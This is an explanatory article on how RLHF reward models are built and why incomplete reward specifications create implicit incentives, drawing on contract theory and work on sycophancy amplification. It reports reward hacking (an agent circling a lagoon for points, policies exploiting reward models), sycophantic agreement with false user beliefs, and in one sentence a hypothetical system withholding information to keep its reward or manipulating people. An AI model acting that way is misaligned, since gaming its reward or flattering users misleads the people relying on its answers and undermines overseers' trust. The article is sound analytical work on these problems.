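# Incomplete reward specification and the incentives created by human feedback in reinforcement learning

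## How a reward is learned from human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on goals that nobody can write down in full. In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a request for advice comes with no such number. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) explains that RLHF serves such cases, where an explicit reward function is hard to write. One model learns from many people's comparisons to rate any piece of text, and its ratings become the reward for a second model.

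The method took its present form in a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers had used it on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat by 2023. The reward it produces is an incomplete specification, which is a statement of the objective that omits some outcomes or qualities that matter to the people it serves. No document lists everything that earns a good rating, so whatever raters tend to favour becomes part of what training rewards, whether or not anyone intended it.

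### From a prompt to a reward

A language model that has only been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict web text, mostly just continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

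Developers begin to close that gap with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. RLHF then trains the fine-tuned model further. At this stage the model is called the *policy*, because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking (the prompt is Lambert's). Developers sample two responses from the policy. One curtly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other says that this sounds stressful, suggests a single run-through and a couple of points to get across, and recommends rest. A rater, a person who scores or compares outputs, reads both and picks one. Developers record the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, its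 2022 model that set the pattern for later systems.

Developers use those choices to train the reward model. They usually start with the instruction-tuned model and change its output to a single number that scores a prompt and response together. They then adjust the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Because it has to score text that no rater has seen, it must learn features that tend to go with being chosen, rather than memorise the comparisons. In the presentation example, those features may include warmth and length, since the warmer reply was also longer. The data don't include the rater's reasons, which could show how much each mattered.

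### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives ln 9, about 2.20.

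The reward model is fitted by minimizing its average loss over the recorded choices. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the rater picked, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. If raters split 75/25 between A and B, the average loss is 0.69 at a reward gap of zero, 0.56 at a gap of 1.10 and 0.65 at a gap of 2.20. The best fit is at 1.10, where the predicted split matches the real one. A gap of 2.20 exaggerates the majority's preference and gives nearly as large a loss as ignoring that preference.

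Scores on this scale have no absolute meaning. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a high score means only that a response would probably beat others to the same prompt. The formula also assumes each response has one underlying strength, which people's choices measure with some noise. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well. However, a 25% minority produces the same gap of 1.10 whether those raters clicked carelessly or wanted something different from an answer.

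### The training objective

In the last stage the policy answers a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores the answers. Raters' judgements reach the policy only through those scores. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

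with the penalty, like the reward, averaged over prompts.

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The first term is the average score $r(x,y)$ over the responses the policy produces, and it rises when the policy gives more probability to responses that the reward model scores highly. The second term is a penalty based on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the base policy from which this stage began. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the base policy would rarely have given. Developers choose the number $\beta$, which sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

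Suppose the earlier responses A and B, whose rewards differ by 1.10, are the only possible responses, and the base policy gives each a probability of 50%. Raising A's probability to 90% increases the expected reward by 0.4 × 1.10, or 0.44, and produces a divergence of 0.37 from the base policy. The penalty is $\beta$ times that divergence, so it is about 0.04 when $\beta$ is 0.1, well below the gain in reward, but 0.74 when $\beta$ is 2, which is more than the gain.

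The penalty limits how far training moves the policy from its starting point. It is needed because the reward model was trained on the kind of text the policy was producing when raters compared its outputs. The model's scores are unreliable for very different text, and without the penalty, training would push the policy towards text whose scores happen to be too high. The penalty can't correct scores that are already wrong for text close to the starting point.

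The reward in standard RLHF is a single number for a whole response. If the warm reply scores well, that number does not separate the effect of the sentence of sympathy from that of the practical advice, and training raises the probability of the entire text.

### What raters have in front of them

Raters give their preferences through simple interfaces. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces several, including an early one from Anthropic that shows two candidate replies at the bottom of a conversation. ChatGPT has shown users two completions side by side, the public comparison site Arena adds a button for a tie, and other products use thumbs up or down. Anthropic's early work recorded preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal before training the reward model. A choice between two replies is also relative,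 so the "chosen" reply may be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

Raters don't rely on instinct alone. They follow written instructions, which can be long. Lambert describes "intricate documents with extensive details, corner cases, and priorities", which the developer and the company supplying the raters agree on before work starts. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are a well-known public example. Such instructions give aims, examples and sometimes an order of priority, but they seldom specify how much a reassuring tone should count against a missing caveat. The rater then submits a verdict without recording how they weighed such factors.

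*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers raters who use the same list of criteria to judge plans for undoing damage that an AI agent has caused on a computer. The raters may still give the criteria different weights in different situations, and a reward model trained on their choices learns those weights even though no one has stated them.

Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice, on top of the choice of raters, and in 2023 they knew of no public research into its effects. Outsiders still have little to study, since Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. He also notes that the instructions leave out some tendencies because nobody thinks to include them. His example is sycophancy, which is agreeing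 with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

The reward model therefore predicts human approval. Casper and colleagues distinguish approval from what is desirable, and a policy trained on the reward model can exploit the gap between them. For a similar reason, Lambert and colleagues prefer the name "reward model", because they see the model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

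### Three ways to state an objective

Human ratings have two main alternatives. The simpler one is a programmed test, which scores an output by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether a piece of software passes its tests. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the same answer always gets the same score, that the test costs almost nothing to run, and that developers can reason about what they are pushing the model towards. But the task has to be checkable, and open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that even with a test for correctness, developers still have to decide whether to reward style or length as well, and by how much.

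The other alternative to a learned reward is a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a model judge (a model doing a rater's job) uses to score each output. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts reward models, which represent "overall quality" implicitly, with rubrics, which break quality into subgoals that a person can read. The advantage of a learned reward is its breadth. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference-based reward models as broadly applicable but potentially opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine can check.

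Developers now combine several kinds of objective in one system. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward system covering more than 20 tasks. Rules score some outputs, a model compares others with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data scores responses to open-ended queries, with engagement and helpfulness among its stated aims. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that uses task-specific verifiers where a check exists, a preference-trained reward model where none does, and a rubric with a model judge for research reports. The judge originally gave three grades, but the developers reduced them to two because the middle grade, "partially satisfied", often disagreed with experts' preferences.

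*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work suggesting that combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions works better than using either alone.

Many recent systems use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment of the candidate responses before scoring them. These models still learn from human choices. NVIDIA trained the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference judgements, along with votes from Arena and synthetic safety data. The report cites evidence that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. Half a year later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and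 more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that substantial failures remain even with generative reward models. NVIDIA responded by building a larger generative reward model.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also describes how NVIDIA separated training objectives by training more than ten specialist "teacher" models. The software-engineering teacher earned its reward by passing hidden tests. The chat teacher's reward came from a reward model that follows written principles when they are supplied and otherwise judges general helpfulness and quality. A student model then learned to match each teacher's probabilities on the student's own outputs, a technique called on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes combining more than ten teachers in the same way. A tendency in the chat ratings can therefore reach the final model indirectly, through the probabilities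 it learns from the chat teacher.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much weight human ratings carry in any of these systems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but warns that developers often document these practices only partly. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

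### Implicit incentives

An implicit incentive is a gain in reward for a feature of the output that nobody wrote down as a goal. For example, suppose a teacher marks essays by overall impression and tends to give neat handwriting an extra half mark. Handwriting isn't in the school's marking policy, and the teacher might sincerely deny that it counts. But neatness still tends to raise marks, so the class's handwriting may well improve over a year.

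The same thing happens with the reply to the nervous presenter. If raters tend to prefer warmth across thousands of comparisons, the fitted scores include some credit for warmth, and training makes warm replies more probable, even to people who only wanted a checklist.

A policy doesn't have to work out what raters reward, as a pupil might work out what earns the half mark. Lambert writes that the reinforcement learning stage "shifts parameters to make good tokens more likely", where tokens are the word fragments that a model writes. The training algorithm makes this change from outside the policy, after the response has been written and scored. The procedure doesn't require the policy to have beliefs about raters or want their approval. Some policies may come to represent what raters like, but the incentive shapes those that don't just as well. Casper and colleagues write that RLHF will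 incentivise misleading behaviour wherever people can be tricked into approving of it. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because training makes confident wrong answers more common if raters score them highly.

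## Why every reward specification leaves things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that no list of what should earn a good rating will ever be complete. If they are right, a longer list won't fully solve the problem of unlisted preferences, such as raters' taste for warmth, ending up in a policy. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, draw their argument from the study of contracts, where people have faced the same difficulty for much longer.

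### The argument from contracts

An employer who wants a worker to serve her interests could, in theory, offer a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. With the right terms, the worker always earns the most by doing what is best for the employer. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the reward function, which gives a value to every combination of state and action. Its designer intends all of those values to be right.

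Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people routinely can't write complete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward designers face the same obstacles, and they call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, a flawed reward need not be a sign of careless engineering. Their argument depends on how well the obstacles carry over from contracts to rewards. They give a table that pairs the reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for misspecified rewards.

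Reward specifications leave things out partly because their designers are limited. People can't think of every contingency, which economists call bounded rationality, and the contingencies a reward designer forgets show up as harmful side effects. Thinking through more contingencies also costs money. A lawyer stops drafting when one more clause would cost more than the dispute it might prevent, and an engineer stops refining a reward for much the same reason. Some contract terms are useless even if the drafter thinks of them, because no court could verify whether the condition held. Similarly, a designer may know what to reward but not how to implement it. A developer might like to reward advice for leaving the user better off a year later, but has no practical way to measure that during training.

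Contracts and reward specifications can also be incomplete by choice. Parties to a contract who expect to learn more may leave terms open and plan to renegotiate, as developers plan to revise a reward once they see what behavior it produces. The parties may also leave a gap for a third party with better information, such as a court, to fill if a dispute arises. Human feedback resembles this use of a third party, since a rater judges a response after it has been written.

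The analogy between contracts and rewards is loosest in the table's last row, strategic behaviour. A seller may avoid raising a risk because doing so would reveal something about the goods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that designers and machines don't bargain like this, but they offer two rough counterparts. A designer may deliberately hide some information from a learning system so that it copes better with new settings. A more advanced system that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to keep the old one. The argument doesn't depend on this row, because limits on foresight, effort and measurement are enough to support it.

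If a contract doesn't mention hurricanes, the parties have to settle what it means when one comes. A reward function, by contrast, returns a number for any input, even if its designer forgot something. When the function is written by hand, whatever the designer forgot usually adds nothing to the number, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. But a reward model fitted to ratings can assign higher rewards to features that raters liked but didn't mention, so leaving something out of the raters' instructions can create an implicit incentive.

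### Incomplete, mistaken and ambiguous specifications

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give an example of an incomplete contract that looks complete, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party intends delivery to be due if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment to be due if the peas are rotten, but the contract has no term for either case.

The same contract is also ambiguous, and planning for hurricanes would not fix that. An ambiguous term covers the case but supports more than one reading. For example, two people who agree to the contract on a Monday may disagree about which day "next Tuesday" is. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) give the requirement "no harmful bias" as an example for language models, because the meanings of "harmful" and "bias" both depend on context.

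A mistaken specification covers a case but assigns it the wrong reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it, and the developers assumed the score would still reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

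That reward was arguably incomplete too, since it omitted finishing, but adding a bonus for finishing might not have fixed it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit for an intermediate step towards a goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time, which lowers its average reward. Staying at the intermediate step earns a small reward repeatedly, so a policy that maximises average reward never leaves it.

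The boat's reward needed a different term for the targets. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for hitting them as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, and warns that such rewards can change which behaviour scores best. If the boat had gained points for getting closer to the finish and lost them for moving away, a full circle would have earned no net points.

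The vase example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is a purer case of omission. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room that has no obstacles. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward for carrying boxes is correct, but it gives the vase no value, so the robot ignores the vase and may knock it over. A designer can add a term for vases, but the next obstacle may be something else the reward omits, such as a laptop or a cat.

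Human feedback is a good remedy for the boat's circling. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount might have prevented it, since a person watching would mark the behaviour down without having predicted it. But this works only for faults that a rater can see, and a rater may miss a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph of medical advice.

### Implied terms

Suppose the owner of the boxes instead hires a person under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases. She will walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to *implied terms*, obligations that law and custom add to the express words of an agreement. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose her job or damage her reputation with other employers, and she may feel guilty or ashamed. Because she and her employer can both foresee this, he can safely hire her on such a short contract. Custom also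 protects her, since nobody would read the contract as requiring her to finish the job after he has locked her out.

The implied term is more complicated than "don't break things". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about a broken vase. They then imagine that the vase is sacred, and that the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A general penalty for disturbing the surroundings, which researchers have proposed as a remedy for side effects, doesn't distinguish between these cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine that can predict what a given community would condemn, as the worker does, and that counts that condemnation against an action. They don't recommend building one community's norms into the machine, which they think is as hopeless as writing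 a complete contract.

They wrote this in 2018, before there were chat models trained on enormous amounts of human text. Such text is full of people blaming and excusing one another, so a model trained on it should be able to make many of these predictions. Stanczak and colleagues agree that language models absorb many signals about norms and values, but they argue that the rules of particular contexts have had too little attention. Their example is a model that recommends an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. Their position paper, which Hadfield co-wrote, doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes. Current models plausibly know a great deal about implied terms, but this literature doesn't establish how much.

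A model that can describe a norm does not necessarily count condemnation for breaking it as a cost. Raters apply some norms that the instructions leave out. For example, they are likely to mark down a rude or reckless answer even if nothing tells them to, and the reward model learns from that. However, they can mark down only the breaches they notice, so training can make other breaches more common, even if the model describes the norm correctly when asked.

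### Learning the missing terms from examples

One reply to the contract argument is that developers no longer need to write the terms down. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that implicit specifications suit moral behaviour better than explicit rules do. They point out that neural networks trained on examples have overtaken earlier methods in translation, image recognition and other tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't state rules for producing one. They also cite a theoretical result that, for a common type of network, the number of simple rules needed to reproduce its behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

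LaCroix and Bengio also object to explicit rules because a system that maximises a reward under fixed constraints often settles on the boundary of what the constraints allow, as a company may pursue profit up to the edge of the law. A small mistake in where the boundary lies then allows harm. They show that the system settles on the boundary in simple linear problems, and acknowledge that this isn't true in general.

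Their evidence supports the claim that networks can represent judgements nobody can spell out, but it doesn't show that the training data contain the right ones. A translation system learns from good translations, whereas a reward model learns from what raters approve of. Learning the reward therefore replaces an incomplete list of criteria with incomplete ratings.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply. They consider a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and an agent capable enough to find the policy that maximises it. Let $r^*$ be the designer's true reward and $\hat r$ the stand-in, or proxy, that the agent maximises. For results to stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$ must satisfy

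$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big).$$

Here $q$ is roughly how well the designer fares when the agent maximises an arbitrary reward, and Marklund and colleagues take $q$ to be close to zero. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ stands for a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The divergence between the two coins reflects the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other factor reflects contingency planning, since a given safe outcome may be out of reach. The highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome is $p$, so the designer has to identify about $1/p$ safe outcomes.

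To illustrate with invented numbers, let the threshold be 0.5, $q$ be 0.001 and $p$ be one in a million. The divergence is about 4 bits, so the bound is about 4 million bits. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so raters would have to make at least about 4 million choices. Marklund and colleagues suppose far larger figures for an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

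The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people dislike one broken vase gives the agent no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within each group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound stays about as large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But neither version describes a reward model that starts out with broad knowledge of what people value. The theorem gives a clear reason why a finite set of ratings may fall short, though its numbers are of little use for estimating how many ratings a chat model needs.

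### Rewarding what can be measured

Economic theory gives a reason to expect a quality to decline when a reward omits it, which makes the omission more serious. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. It opens with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well.

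In the model, the worker divides a single pool of effort among tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply it to a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no such care is worth nothing to her. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows her wishes. If she adds a bonus for punctuality, he can earn more only by working on punctuality, so he moves all his effort there. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a multiple of measured performance, and the best of these therefore has no bonus.

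Earlier theory had explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk. It does require that the tasks compete for the contractor's effort. When work on one task makes the other easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the task that the employer can measure.

Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort to divide between the accuracy, $a$, and polish, $p$, of an answer, and that the answer's true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{p}$, so each extra unit of either quality adds less than the one before. Training maximises a rating that may give accuracy less than its full weight.

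| Weight on accuracy in the rating | Accuracy $a$ | Polish $p$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Half | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| A quarter | 0.59 | 9.41 | 3.83 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

If the rating gives accuracy a quarter of its proper weight, it becomes $\tfrac14\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{p}$, which is highest when $p$ is 16 times $a$. Accuracy nearly disappears even though raters still give it some credit. The true value falls more slowly, by 5% at half weight, 14% at a quarter and 29% when the rating ignores accuracy.

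Whether such a rating does harm also depends on where the policy started. If the untrained policy used only 6 of its 10 units, split evenly, its answers would be worth 3.46. Training on the quarter-weight rating would raise that value to 3.83, but training on a rating that ignored accuracy would lower it to 3.16.

A language model has no fixed pool of effort, so the analogy holds only if something else is scarce. That could be space in a short answer, or probability, since a policy that assigns more probability to confident answers must assign less to hedged ones. In other cases, accuracy and polish may improve together, because working through a calculation carefully can make an explanation both clearer and more correct. Experiments are needed to measure how much the two compete.

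Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that sending a robot for coffee, which seems like one task to the person asking, is really two, because the robot must also avoid harming people in the break room. With a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward, but accommodating other drivers is hard. They use the multitask result to suggest that a deliberately weak reward for speed may be best if the reward for cooperation is unreliable. A developer using RLHF can weaken the incentive created by the ratings by raising $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base policy. But this weakens the incentive for everything the ratings reward, including accuracy.

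### An agent without interests

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves raise the objection that the contractor in that model has his own interests, while an AI system arguably has none. People bring their own aims to a job, so an employer has to pay them to put hers first. A designer chooses an AI system's goal, so on the face of it the system's goal should never conflict with the designer's.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that a system's goal comes from the reward as stated, which may differ from what the designer wants. Once training begins on that reward, the system and the designer are in effect two players, each trying to do well by a different measure, sometimes at the other's expense. The paper calls such systems "weakly strategic". Its argument doesn't depend on the more speculative possibility of "strongly strategic" systems, which might rewrite their own rewards,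 alter their hardware or manipulate people.

The reply is sound, though "strategic" is a strong word. A gap between the score and the intended goal was enough to make the boat circle. The parts of contract theory that do depend on a worker's private aims, such as bargaining over pay or compensation for risk, apply less well to models. Stanczak and colleagues stretch the analogy too far when they say that a model that fails to learn the desired output has rejected the contract, because training involves no offer that a model could reject.

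A robot's lack of interests of its own can also make things worse. The worker walks around the vase partly because she cares about her wages, reputation and conscience, which give her a reason to follow implied terms. A robot with no stake in anything beyond its reward has no such reason to avoid the vase.

### When an incomplete objective leaves people worse off

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about omitted attributes without assuming anything about an agent's interests. In the paper's model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each of them. The agent maximises a proxy that rises with each of some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. A constraint, such as limited time or money, prevents all the attributes from rising together.

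If the agent's changes to the world settle at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could get a better score by reducing it and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the omitted attribute can go.

The main theorem gives conditions, listed below, under which maximising the proxy eventually brings people's true utility down to or below any given level, however low.

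- The set of feasible states that give people at least any chosen utility must be compact. In this setting, that means no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state remains both possible and acceptable.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The lower the chosen utility, the further it may have to fall.
- The agent must keep going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, and the proxy must stay the same throughout.

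The compactness condition rules out cases where more of one attribute can always make up for less of another. If utility were $x+y$ and the constraint were $x+y\le 10$, the agent could take 1,000 from $y$, add 1,000 to $x$ and leave people no worse off. Compactness holds when, among other conditions, the benefit from each attribute per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Trades that help at first therefore become harmful as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee of unlimited loss.

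"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends online content. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard. As the system optimizes this reward, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. True utility ends up lower than it started, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

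Under these formulas, the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two attributes are zero, which gives a total of 14.14. If no attribute can go below zero, the loss stops there. For the same reason, the loss stops at 3.16 in the accuracy and polish example. Unlimited harm is guaranteed only if an omitted attribute can get worse without limit.

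RLHF only partly meets these conditions. The proxy in the theorem ignores the omitted attributes completely, while a reward model may give some weight to a neglected quality. The closest match is a quality that raters can't perceive at all, such as the accuracy of a claim they can't check. Developers can also replace the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who regularly updates it to cover what people currently care about most can guarantee improvement, as long as the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. Collecting new ratings on a policy's latest outputs is similar, but it adds a neglected quality to the proxy only if raters can now perceive that quality.

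Developers can also stop well short of maximising the proxy, as the penalty in RLHF encourages. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that maximises $\lambda$ times the proxy reward, minus its divergence from a harmless baseline. This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with $\beta$ equal to $1/\lambda$. They prove that if the proxy contains any information at all, however little, the agent can beat the baseline with some proxy and some value of $\lambda$, provided that the policies making up the baseline aren't all equally good. The proof doesn't give the right $\lambda$ for a given reward model, so developers have to find out by experiment how far they can train before losses in the omitted qualities exceed the gains.

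## How a tendency in the ratings becomes a trained behaviour

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does but aren't sure. It doesn't, but suppose raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), who use this question as one of their examples, derive how training on such a preference changes a model's behaviour. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but their central result holds for any feature of a response, including warmth and length.

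### How training reweights the base policy

The reciprocal of the penalty weight in the RLHF objective, $\lambda = 1/\beta$, is handier here than $\beta$ itself, because a larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure: training pushes the policy further from its starting point towards higher reward. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for this reciprocal.) If the policy can take any form at all, the objective has an exact solution:

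$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

The trained policy's probability for each response is the base policy's probability multiplied by the weight $e^{\lambda r}$ and divided by the average weight $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores 1.10 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 3 when $\lambda$ is 1 and by a factor of 9 when $\lambda$ is 2. Real training only approximates this result, but proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, should come close if it runs nearly to convergence on a flexible enough model.

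Now let $g$ measure some feature of a response, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under the trained policy is a weighted average over the base policy's responses, $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\lambda r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$. Subtracting the base policy's own average leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z}.$$

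The covariance is positive, and the feature becomes more common, exactly when, among the responses that the base policy already produces, those with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. The reason for this correlation doesn't matter. A feature can become more common even if raters never thought about it and it had no influence on their choices, as long as it tends to appear in responses that score well.

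For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula becomes a comparison between two groups. Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of the agreeing answers and of the others, which correct the user. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

In a simplified example, all agreeing answers to the muscle question have one reward and all correcting answers have another. The base policy agrees 30% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for agreeing is therefore higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

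| Pressure $\lambda$ | Penalty weight $\beta$ | Weight of an agreeing answer relative to a correcting one | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | – | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

The reward model in this illustration predicts exactly how raters split, and 45% of them prefer the correction. Yet at the highest pressure the correction almost disappears, because the objective favours the response with the higher score instead of matching the proportion of votes. A slight majority among raters is therefore enough to make the policy's behaviour nearly uniform.

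The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, effectively escapes amplification. That seems too strong if the pressure is high, because only a policy that never agrees is safe at any pressure. With the same 0.20 gap, a base policy that agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at $\lambda=10$ and 36% at $\lambda=20$.

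### Weak pressure, strong pressure and best-of-N

When $\lambda$ is small, $e^{\lambda r}$ is close to $1+\lambda r$, so the change in a feature is roughly $\lambda$ times its covariance with the reward itself. Agreement is either present or absent, so under this approximation it rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. In the muscle illustration, the approximation gives a rise of 4.2 percentage points at $\lambda=1$, compared with an exact figure of 4.4. At $\lambda=20$ it gives 84 points, which would take agreement past 100%.

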